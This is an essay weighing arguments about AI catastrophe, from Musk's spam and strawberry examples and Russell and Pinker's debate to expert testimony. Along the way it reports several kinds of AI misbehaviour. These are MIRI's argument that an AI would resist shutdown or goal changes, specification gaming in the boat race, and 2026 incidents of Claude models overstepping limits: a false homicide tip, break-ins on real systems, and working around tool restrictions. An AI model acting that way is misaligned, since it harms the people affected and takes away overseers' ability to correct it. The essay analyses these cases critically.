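Musk gave the spam example in October 2014, in an on-stage interview with Walter Isaacson. Fortune (2014) reports that the machine in the example, which would remove humans to get rid of spam, was "involved in recursive self-improvement", meaning that it keeps redesigning itself and each redesign makes it better at the next. The audience laughed, according to IBTimes UK. Isaacson then asked whether people could escape to Mars, and Business Insider quotes Musk as answering that such a disaster would more likely than not follow them.

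Suppose the system in the joke has a score that depends only on how much spam there is. People write spam, or write the programs that send it, so a world without people would have no spam and get a perfect score. Losing the people would not lower the score.

But a filter that blocks every email also gets a perfect score, and blocking every email is much easier than killing everyone. Musk's example shows that human extinction would score as well as a flawless filter, but he left out why a clever system would choose extinction. To do so, the system would have to plan ahead. If it blocked all email, people would notice and repair it, and the spam would come back, so a system planning to keep spam at zero for good would have a reason to treat people as an obstacle.

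His strawberry example, from *Vanity Fair* in 2017, makes it clearer why people would be in the way. In a summary by the columnist Matt Levine, quoted in an essay on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly, an AI with the task of picking strawberries redesigns itself to do this more effectively. It might maximise its output by destroying civilisation and turning the entire surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Unlike spam, which can't fall below zero, strawberries could always increase in number, and growing them takes land that people are using.

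The obvious answer is to give the picker a limited task, such as picking the ripe strawberries in one field by Friday. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a system can never be completely certain it has met a limited goal, so it might keep using up resources to check. That is possible, but a designer could tell the system to stop once it was 99 percent sure. Musk's example depends on a designer who asks for as much as possible and sets no limit, which is presumably what he meant in 2018 by an "open-ended utility function".

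### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

A misspecified objective is a goal given to an AI system that leaves out something its designers care about. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, explained the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Lanier's essay of the same year. He worried that machines would become very good at making decisions, where "good" means only that the decisions score well on whatever objective people wrote down. He dismissed the idea that machines would become conscious and turn evil.

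He argued that if a system chooses the values of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

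For example, a system might divide 100 hectares between strawberries, *s*, and houses, *h*, so that *s* + *h* = 100. Its objective is to maximize *s*, which is only one of the two variables. The highest score comes from *s* = 100 and *h* = 0, so the system removes every house. The objective doesn't penalize houses, but the land under them could hold more strawberries.

Russell was right to say "often" rather than "always". If the objective also leaves out the colour of the farm gate, the system gains nothing by repainting it and will probably leave it alone. The things in danger are those that take up something the system could use for its goal, as houses take up land. A stronger system would find more ways to use the world for its goal than a weak one, so it would endanger more of what the designers forgot.

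Adding houses to the objective isn't enough either. If the objective is *s* + 0.5*h*, the system still removes all the houses, because every hectare it converts gains half a point. If houses count for slightly more than strawberries, it removes all the strawberries instead. To keep some of both, the designers have to make each extra hectare of either count for less than the one before, for example with √*s* + √*h*, which gives 50 hectares of each. So even for two variables on one farm, they must correctly specify both what matters and how much it matters at every level.

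### Why different goals lead to the same means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals make the same means useful. MIRI relied on it in 2014 when it answered Pinker and others who had commented on Lanier's essay. Its example was a superhuman system that only wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible:

1. More computers would produce more digits, so it is useful to turn all available resources into computers.
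2. People might switch the system off, or build a rival AI that competes with it, and then there would be fewer digits. So it is useful to remove people's ability to interfere.
3. Neither step depends on anything about pi. The same reasoning works for strawberries, or for nearly any other goal.

MIRI added that a system would benefit from improving itself and from protecting its goal. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, had asked what a machine would gain by making itself impossible to alter. The answer is that the system would judge any change by its current goal, and if people replaced that goal, nobody would be working on it anymore. MIRI made an exception for a system that trusts someone else to change it better than it could change itself, but didn't expect a superhuman system to trust humans that way.

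This argument supplies the step that Musk left out of the spam example, and is the main reason to believe that people might be unable to correct a strong system. A program with an ordinary bug does nothing to stop people from fixing it, but if MIRI is right, a system that plans well enough has a reason to prevent the fix, whatever its goal.

The argument is about what would be useful to a system, though, and a system may not do everything that would be useful. AlphaGo would have benefited from more computers, but it only chose moves on a Go board and had no way to consider getting more computers. For a system that understood its situation, fighting people might still be a bad plan because it would probably lose. MIRI's claim, however, was about superhuman systems, which might win. The phrase "almost any goal" also covers all the goals someone could write down. Developers don't choose among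 those at random, so we can't infer from the claim how likely they are to build a system with a dangerous goal.

### Pinker's objections

Pinker thought the whole fear came from confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his comment on Lanier's essay, which MIRI quotes, he wrote that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that history's murderous tyrants were products of natural selection in one species of primate, which nobody has to copy when building a computer.

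Musk had invited this objection when he brought up *Terminator* on television. The New York Times (2018), in an account of his quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg, summed up his fear as machines that "could turn against us", but added that he wanted the industry to think about unintended consequences. The machines in the spam and strawberry examples feel nothing about people, so Pinker's objection doesn't refute them, though it would refute a fear that machines will resent us. MIRI accepted Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't determine goals, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, and said it was worried about machines taking over as a means to some other end.

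Pinker answered this in a podcast debate with Russell, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He denied that complex systems must try to survive. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

MIRI had said that survival is useful when the goal requires it, not that every intelligent system puts its own survival first. Pinker's bee is a good counterexample only to the second claim, because its goal sometimes requires it to die. His phone doesn't plan, so it can't take steps to protect anything. A better test would be a system that could plan and had a goal it could achieve only by continuing to run, but Pinker didn't discuss one.

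His stronger objection was that the examples depend on foolish designers, who give a machine one vague goal and control of the whole planet without testing it first. He argued that they also depend on a foolish machine, since no intelligent system would pursue one goal regardless of everything else. Even a car, he noted, has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. He also quoted Russell's own remark that engineers just talk about building bridges, without adding that the bridges don't fall down.

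Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. Together, a system's goals amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the question is whether that ranking matches what people want. He thought a list of a thousand goals would probably still leave out a million things. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, because nobody can change it at present, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

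Pinker contradicts himself about the foolish machine. Earlier in the conversation, he agreed with the philosopher David Hume that reason can't choose our goals for us. If so, a system could be brilliant at pursuing a single terrible goal, and he can't call such a system "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean "behaves as we would wish".

Pinker has a better case about the foolish designers. The strawberry picker is a thought experiment, and no company is trying to build it. Russell accepted that Bostrom's similar story about a machine that makes paperclips was an illustration, not a forecast. But he didn't think testing would be enough to find the subtler mistakes that real designers make. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed an error in the division circuit. Testers can at least check the result of a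 division against the right answer. To test a system that acts in the world, developers would have to simulate the world and everything the system might do in it.

Russell proposes building systems that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask and to accept correction. He admitted that this could also go wrong, because people's preferences change, and it might be easier for a system to change what they want than to provide it.

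Pinker also pointed out that because people's reactions are chaotic and experiments take time, nobody can predict everything an AI system might do, and the system couldn't predict everything people might do either. It would make mistakes, and its plans would often fail. Russell agreed that a machine able to foresee a person's whole life was "complete nonsense". But a machine could do a great deal of damage with far less foresight than that.

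As evidence, Russell borrowed an idea from the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who suggested treating the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that pursues profit, has an objective that leaves out the climate, and has outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker thought a simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. The O'Reilly essay takes a similar view of the strawberry picker. Its author once drove past a parking lot in Silicon Valley that had been a strawberry farm until the government interned the farmer during the Second World War because he was Japanese. The essay concludes that fears of AI are really fears of ourselves.

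Both stories support the claim that people and organisations can do great harm by leaving something out of their decisions, but they are poor evidence that nobody could correct a machine in time. Fossil fuels have taken more than a century to do their damage, and for much of that time people knew about it and could have acted.

Pinker's last complaint was about the argument that extinction would be so bad that even a minuscule chance of it deserves attention. By that reasoning, he said, we should also worry about the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be sensible to ask whether this was a good idea. Pinker is right that the size of a possible disaster isn't enough reason to worry about it. But Russell gives a specific reason to worry about advanced AI, which is that companies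 are trying to build it.

### Lanier's objection

Lanier agreed that machines could kill a lot of people, but thought Musk was worried about the wrong part of them. He imagined a small, cheap assassination drone that anyone can make on a 3-D printer, and asked what difference it makes whether teenagers or terrorists send the drones out to kill people or an AI program does. He called the focus on the algorithm "a massive misdirection" because the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and he argued that society has to find a way to control the drones.

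Musk agreed about the drones. In an interview with Axios, he said someone could already build a cheap swarm of them, and that "No new technology is needed." But he thought propaganda might be an even bigger threat. It also requires no new devices, since it can reach people through the screens they already own.

In a footnote, MIRI compared Lanier's view to saying that humans rule the planet because of our actuators rather than our intelligence. The comparison is a good one, because gorillas have much stronger arms than people, but people decide what happens to gorillas. People also invented the drone in Lanier's story, and a system that could invent things would not be limited to today's actuators.

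Russell gives another answer in his comment. A system connected to the internet can reach billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure, so it can use other people's machines and get people to do things for it. Lanier himself complains in his essay about programs that recommend what people should read and whom they should date, and he says that people often just accept the advice. Those programs affect what people do even though they have no drones.

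Lanier's advice is still useful. If nobody knows how to write a safe goal, it makes sense to limit what a system can reach, which people can do without settling what its goals are. Limiting its reach becomes harder as people connect AI to more things.

### The boat race

In December 2016 OpenAI published *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which describes an example of a misspecified objective. OpenAI had been training an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route and get no direct reward for moving along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

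The agent instead learned to steer in a circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

Google DeepMind (2020) discusses the boat as a case of "specification gaming", in which a system satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended result. Designers of such games often give small rewards along the way, because an agent rewarded only at the finish may never reach it. These rewards are safe if they depend only on how far the agent has moved towards the finish, so that it gains a point for each marker it passes going forwards and loses a point for each one it passes going back. Any full circle then adds up to zero. In CoastRunners every circle earned points, so with enough time, circling was bound to score more than finishing once.

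The boat example counters part of Pinker's objection. The designers weren't fools, the task was easy to describe, and their mistake is obvious only in hindsight. The agent had no wish to dominate anyone. But people watched the agent, understood what it was doing and could stop it at any time, so the example is no evidence for the premise about correction. OpenAI also chose it because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often objectives go wrong.

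### Unintended actions on real websites in 2026

Ten years later, AI systems were having accidents outside games. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

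The case in which a model submitted a form to the police is the closest to Russell's argument. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The tip ended up as spam and did not reach an investigator.

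The people who wrote those instructions were trying to prevent harm and had thought of five kinds, but they didn't think of inventing evidence about a murder. Russell would have predicted such an omission. A human tester with the same list would have known not to invent the evidence.

Claude had done worse things earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests of hacking skill in which models broke into other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. This was a more familiar kind of accident, in which people made a mistake about the model's surroundings. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models kept to their assigned tasks and weren't pursuing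 goals of their own.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Neither a setup error nor a gap in the instructions fully explains this. The institute had left internet access on deliberately, and when it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

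In his dispute with Russell, Pinker expected an intelligent system to take account of side effects, while Musk's examples involve machines that give them no weight. Mythos 5 could describe what was wrong with the attack but carried it out anyway. So a system may understand what people care about without acting on it, and better understanding alone won't prevent accidents.

Anthropic gave a similar diagnosis in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It blamed the earlier incidents partly on its own security practices, and partly on models that reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and took harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic had already said in an April 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its best model had "dangerous coherent goals", but that it had seen the model take improper actions to complete tasks. Musk feared roughly the same thing about Page's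 machines, on a far larger scale, that developers could cause harm without malice even while trying to avoid it.

The evidence about correction is mixed, because Anthropic acted once it knew about the problems but was slow to find them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) confirms that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic also built a program that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. But the Philadelphia police complained that detecting and reporting the false tip had taken two months. One of the four break-ins happened in January, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant records. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe.

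The seven-month delay did little harm here because the models weren't doing anything worse in the meantime. Musk's argument depends on a system that would do something worse and could also keep people from shutting it down. None of these incidents tested that, since Anthropic could switch off the internet connection. They also happened mostly in tests, and the developers had removed the usual safeguards for the hacking tests, so the rate of one in five is weak evidence about ordinary use. However, Pinker advised testing systems thoroughly before giving them control over anything, and these systems reached the outside world during testing.

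A false tip and some break-ins are not enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The closest a developer has come to an estimate is a report on the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that a model's own actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report predates the incidents of 2026 and covers weaker models.

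Russell himself told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and thought that if people couldn't solve the problem, they would strongly restrict further development. The incidents of 2026 look like the kind of warning he expected. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some releases and paused some training, but neither was stopping development, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

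## Whether being close to the research is a reason to worry

People inside a laboratory can often see trouble before anyone else can. The public learned of most of Claude's accidents from Anthropic, for example, which had the records. Musk emphasized his own access when he told the governors in 2017 about his exposure to cutting-edge AI and immediately added that "people should be really concerned about it". In e-Discovery Team's transcript, he never describes anything he had seen, so he was asking the governors to rely on his exposure alone.

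The insider argument is that those closest to frontier research see evidence of danger that others lack, so they should worry and others should heed them. It combines two arguments, which need different support:

- The argument from trust: people with access are alarmed, so people without access should be alarmed too.
- The argument from access: anyone who sees the research ought to be alarmed by it.

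Musk's remark at the governors' meeting about his exposure to AI appeals to trust. But when some of the politicians doubted that they should regulate a technology still in development, he also said that the government should start by getting "insight" into the research. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, he then predicted, "Once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid," and added his own judgment of that fear, "As they should be."

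The two arguments have different implications for researchers who are calm. If outsiders should trust people with access, they should trust calm researchers too, and that calm is evidence that the danger is small. According to the argument from access, calm researchers have seen the evidence and misjudged it, and Musk has to explain how so many people made the same mistake. There was already evidence against his prediction when he made it, because many researchers in 2017 had better access than he did and were not afraid.

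### What closeness consists of

The argument from trust works only if the person giving the warning has seen something that outsiders haven't, and if it is relevant to how dangerous AI is, not only to how capable it is. The person must also be able to tell what it means, and their warning must depend on what they saw.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compares a layperson choosing between experts who disagree to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Access to a laboratory is likewise separate from the technical skill to understand what goes on in it. A warning about the future also requires skill at forecasting, and it is more credible from someone with nothing to gain by it. People often don't distinguish between these qualities when they call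 somebody "close" to the research.

Musk had access to AI research, first as an investor in DeepMind and then as a co-founder of OpenAI, but he had just left OpenAI when he told the SXSW audience that he was very close to the cutting edge. He had seen much more of the work at both laboratories than the public had, though much less than the people who worked there every day.

His technical skill is more doubtful. In the 2014 discussion under *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one reader objected that being able to "sit in on some cutting edge tech demos", or to chat with chief executives, did not make him an expert. The same reader called Musk a Cassandra, and someone else pointed out that Cassandra was right and nobody believed her. Another reader asked, more usefully, whether Musk's estimate contained any new data about DeepMind that people should take into account, but nobody in the discussion could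 say.

The objection does not settle the matter, because some dangers are obvious to anyone present, such as smoke coming from under a laboratory door. Others take training to recognise. An untrained person looking at an X-ray can miss a tumour or mistake a harmless shadow for one. Watching a program win at Go seems closer to looking at an X-ray, because anyone can see that it won, but it takes training to judge what else the same method could do.

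Musk's account of the Go programs suggests that he sometimes misunderstood the research. In Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript* (2018), an edited record of the SXSW interview, he describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess as well as Go. He said that it could play "basically any game", and that if you gave it the rules it would "literally read the rules" and become superhuman. In fact, AlphaZero's programmers built the rules of each game into the system, and it trained separately for each one. A program that could read any rulebook and then master the game would have been far closer to AGI, so his mistake makes the evidence look much more alarming than it was.

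The same answer contains a good test of his forecasting. Musk said that by the end of the following year, 2019, self-driving would cover "essentially all modes of driving" and be at least 100 to 200 percent safer than a person. He ran Tesla, so nobody had better access to its self-driving work. At the end of 2019 Tesla was still telling its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Earlier in the interview he admitted that people called him optimistic about timelines and that he was trying to recalibrate.

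Access can even make forecasts worse, since someone who sees progress every week may lose sight of how much remains to be done. Some philosophers doubt the forecasts of trained experts too. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance, and that experts share most of the novices' biases. This can't be true of everything experts do, since an AI researcher is much better than a novice at predicting whether a particular network will train properly. But nobody has had any practice at predicting whether AI will threaten civilisation, so on that question Mizrahi's doubts apply to calm researchers as much as to Musk.

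As for freedom from interest, Musk had money and reputation at stake in AI throughout these years, as did nearly everyone else with access.

Musk did least to meet the remaining condition, that the evidence must bear on danger. He told the SXSW audience that AI was "capable of vastly more than almost anyone knows", but the examples he gave were AlphaGo and its successors, which DeepMind had described in published papers. If he had seen something more worrying in private, he may have had to keep it confidential, and the audience then had no way to weigh it. The success of a Go program is evidence of how quickly AI is improving, but it is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Most of the arguments about the danger were in Bostrom's book.

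### How much one warning is worth

None of this makes an insider's warning worthless. Probability theory gives a way to say how much it should count.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that an insider has a 60 percent chance of being alarmed if the danger is real and a 30 percent chance if it is not. Because alarm is twice as likely if the danger is real, hearing one insider's alarm doubles the listener's odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. The warning nearly doubles the listener's estimate, but the danger is still probably not real.

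If ten insiders had each reached their alarm independently, the listener would double the odds ten times. They would become 1,024 to 9, a probability of about 99 percent. But suppose that all ten saw the same demonstration and reacted to it in the same way. For two insiders, with *A*₁ and *A*₂ for their alarm and *D* for the danger being real, the listener should multiply the odds by

[P(*A*₁ | *D*) / P(*A*₁ | not *D*)] × [P(*A*₂ | *A*₁, *D*) / P(*A*₂ | *A*₁, not *D*)]

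The first bracket is 2, as before. Given that the first insider is alarmed, the second bracket compares how likely the second insider is to be alarmed when the danger is real and when it isn't. If the second insider just goes along with the first, the two probabilities are equal, the bracket is 1, and the extra warning adds nothing. Goldman proves this for any belief and any level of reliability. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them give an outsider no more reason to believe him than his own word does.

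Ten people at a demonstration are not quite like that, since each can observe and judge separately. If each of the nine others is 1.05 times as likely to join in the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, all nine joining in multiplies the odds of real danger by about 1.55. That raises the listener's estimate from 18 percent to about 26 percent, far below 99 percent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the principle that agreement adds nothing unless it is independent, and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Dependent agreement can count in at least one way. Someone who hears one person's warning about a demonstration has to wonder whether that person is excitable or misunderstood it. If nine colleagues who were there found it just as alarming, that worry mostly goes away. Their agreement is evidence that the witness is reliable, even if it adds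 little evidence of the danger. The benefit soon runs out, though, because the ninth colleague is unlikely to settle a doubt that the first eight left open.

The people who publicly raised the alarm in 2014 were not very independent of one another. Musk got the idea from Hassabis and then from Bostrom's book, and anyone else who had read the book and talked to the same founders would have been repeating much of the same evidence. But the researchers who weren't alarmed had also gone to the same universities and read the same papers as one another. Goldman thinks this sort of shared influence is extremely common within a field, so an outsider can't settle the question just by counting the people on each side.

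The calculation must also include calm insiders. With the figures above, an insider has a 40 percent chance of being calm if the danger is real and a 70 percent chance if it isn't, so each calm insider multiplies the odds of danger by 4/7. A listener who hears one alarmed insider and one calm one, each with independent evidence, should put the chance that the danger is real at about 11 percent. With two calm insiders and one alarmed one, the chance falls to about 7 percent, which is lower than the listener's starting estimate. Other figures would change the size of these shifts, but calm must count against the danger whenever alarm counts as evidence for it.

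A defender of Musk could fairly reply that insiders who say nothing may still be worried. Suppose insiders rarely speak out because they could lose their jobs, and each has a 2 percent chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 1 percent chance if it isn't. A warning from one insider still doubles the odds that the danger is real, while each insider who keeps quiet lowers them by only about 1 percent. This is why people take whistleblowers seriously even when most of their colleagues have said nothing. The argument is much weaker when researchers have said publicly that they were not worried.

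News coverage further weakens the argument from trust. Alarm is more newsworthy than calm, so the public tends to hear from the most frightened insiders. Suppose there are twenty insiders, again with a 60 percent chance of alarm if the danger is real and 30 percent if it isn't, and each makes up their own mind. The chance that at least one is alarmed is over 99.9 percent in both cases. A listener therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that "someone who has seen the research is terrified." To learn much from insiders, an outsider would need to know what proportion of them are alarmed.

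### Musk's explanation of the calm experts

Someone in the SXSW audience asked Musk how his concern differed from the views of other experts. He replied that the trouble with "so-called experts" is that they think they know more than they do and are smarter than they are. He said they "define themselves by their intelligence" and discount the idea that a machine could be much smarter because they don't like it. He called this wishful thinking. MedCity News, a healthcare news site that reported the interview, gives the phrase as "self-described experts" and adds that he called those who weren't worried "Fools".

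This is a debunking explanation, which accounts for why people hold a belief without giving any reason to think the belief is true. If this one is correct, the experts are calm out of pride and would be calm whether or not AI was dangerous, so their calm shouldn't change the listener's odds. Ignoring it would at most take the listener from 7 percent back to 18 percent, and would add nothing to Musk's own warning.

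Musk gave no evidence that pride was the cause, and that explanation fits badly with the people he knew best. Hassabis was trying to build a machine as intelligent as people, and neither he nor Larry Page disliked the idea of a smarter one. Pride might explain why someone denies that machines could ever be smarter than people, but many of the calm experts denied only that it would happen soon or that it would be a disaster.

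Pride could also have the opposite effect. People who define themselves by their intelligence may overrate what intelligence can do, and so imagine that a clever enough machine could do anything. According to MedCity News, Musk told the audience that in general "we are dumber than we think we are. By a lot," which would also apply to him.

The same kind of explanation can be applied to alarmed insiders. Someone who helps found an AI company may believe that AI could end the world because he likes to think he is working on the most important technology in history. Critics of Musk took this line in 2017. According to a *Vanity Fair* article that KQED quotes, they thought he cared more about "buffing his brand" than about saving the world. They were guessing at his motive, just as Musk was guessing at the experts' motives. Outsiders who accept both explanations should ignore both the calm experts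 and Musk, which puts them back at 10 percent with only the arguments to go on.

Goldman does allow a layperson to use evidence of bias, and he cites a study of research on new cancer drugs as an example of good evidence. It found that 38 percent of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those paid for by drug companies. A comparable study of AI would have to compare experts who have more to lose from the idea of dangerous AI with those who have less, and see whether their opinions differ when their evidence doesn't. Goldman adds that bias helps a layperson choose between two experts only if one is more biased than the other.

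In AI, a company's interests alone don't show which way its statements about risk are biased, because a warning can also be an advertisement. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors how powerful the model is. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes two companies preparing to go public. They had to persuade Wall Street that they were growing fast and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks, which gave them reasons to sound alarmed and reasons to sound calm.

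Outsiders had already argued about this in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The Star's *Is Anthropic’s new AI really that scary* (2026) reports that independent researchers soon showed that existing AI systems could find the same security holes, and that some experts said Anthropic had exaggerated. Pavel Gurvich, who runs the security company Tenzai, complained that independent experts could not fully understand the model's strengths and weaknesses because they could not test it. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but it was unclear whether the model had become better at finding them. Studying what the model did showed that Anthropic's warning and the critics' doubts were each partly right, which speculation about Anthropic's motives could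 not have shown.

### Rutherford and Szilard

Stuart Russell opened his 2014 comment on Lanier's essay with an example of a great expert dismissing something that turned out to be possible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that hopes of getting power from the transmutation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up an atom and releases more neutrons, which break up more atoms.

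Rutherford was closer to the research than Szilard, so anyone judging by closeness alone would have believed the wrong man. Rutherford ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, where two of his colleagues had split the atom the year before. Szilard had fled Germany and had no laboratory. Both men knew the same published physics, which wasn't enough to settle the question. Rutherford's view was sensible for the methods he knew, since his experiments used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a different method, which is an easy mistake for someone who knows the existing ones so well.

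Russell concluded that an authority may call something impossible only hours before a discovery makes it possible. This gives Szilard slightly too much credit, because in September 1933 he had an idea but no element in which it would work, and more than five years passed before chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split. People also retell the story because Szilard was right, while alarms that come to nothing make poorer stories. Russell said that none of this proves that AI will be the end of the world.

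A closer comparison is early 1939, when Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both physicists in New York, had the same evidence that uranium could split. Szilard thought a chain reaction might lead to bombs and wanted physicists to keep their results secret. Fermi thought this was only a remote possibility. According to Szilard's later recollections, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent, and Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if we may die of it.

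Fermi's calm and Szilard's alarm were therefore poor guides to how likely each man thought the danger was. Some people stay calm about a one-in-ten chance of disaster because they think a scientist shouldn't make a fuss over something that probably won't happen, while others are horrified by the same odds. An insider's alarm depends on temperament as well as evidence, so it doesn't measure the danger in the way the argument from trust assumes. Outsiders would learn more from asking insiders for a probability than from asking whether they are scared.

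On 3 March 1939 Szilard found by experiment that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. He wrote that he went home with "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. Physicists in Paris got the same result that spring, and Fermi went on to build the first nuclear reactor. The argument from access is supposed to rest on evidence like this, which was strong enough to change a calm expert's mind and which any physicist with some uranium and a source of neutrons could check. Musk never pointed to a result inside DeepMind or OpenAI that had changed the minds of researchers there in this way.

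### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, outsiders had nothing to check. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the new encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption already in use, but did not explain what they were. It was unclear whether these discoveries were connected to Anthropic's attack. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official told journalists on Thursday that they were not. Anthropic and OpenAI did not issue a joint statement until Saturday 5 December.

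In the statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the newer US standards were unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

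There was good reason for the secrecy, since criminals can use a published attack. But Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that it left outsiders unable to tell whether the weaknesses damaged the mathematics only slightly or broke it completely. Without that information, people online guessed that the most widely used encryption had already been broken, or that the banks had only days or weeks left. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings rattled the markets.

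Earlier the same year, outsiders had been able to check Anthropic's claims. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, and another on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. No system in use was at risk, so Anthropic could publish. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify. It ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could watch it recover keys and forge signatures. The AES result, which only speeds up an attack somewhat, was harder to confirm, and human experts could still be needed to check that a formal proof proves the right thing.

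In December, outsiders had to judge the discovery by who vouched for it: two rival companies, the NSA, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technology chief said that the discovery was new and valid. If the two companies found the same weakness independently, that is strong evidence that it exists. But they did not say that it was the same one, and without the dates nobody outside can check how independent the discoveries were. The British agency heard about the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Its endorsement is strong evidence if its mathematicians then checked the work themselves, but by Goldman's proof it adds nothing to the Americans' endorsement if the agency only repeated what they had said.

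Outsiders could also watch what the insiders did. Anthropic and OpenAI had been several years away from moving their own systems to the newer standards, but they brought the move forward to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, so it is better evidence of what they believe than a press release. The British agency kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but insisted that the deadline was not optional. It may have seen less of the evidence than the companies had, or be less confident that a whole country can change its software quickly.

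An outsider could therefore reasonably believe that the weaknesses were real and be unsure how bad they were. Trusting the speakers is fairly well justified here, because their claim is a narrow mathematical one within their competence, and government experts had also looked into it. That trust is much harder to justify for a forecast about the future of civilisation.

The episode went against Musk's prediction that awareness would make people extremely afraid. Those who had seen the evidence urged everyone to hurry but said the public was in no immediate danger, and those who had seen none of it were the most frightened. This is only one case, and it concerned internet security rather than human extinction. The companies also had a reason to sound calm, because some people wanted the government to restrict their cryptography research. Still, people who know only part of a secret can be more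 frightened than people who know all of it, and someone who hears only that an insider is scared knows only part.

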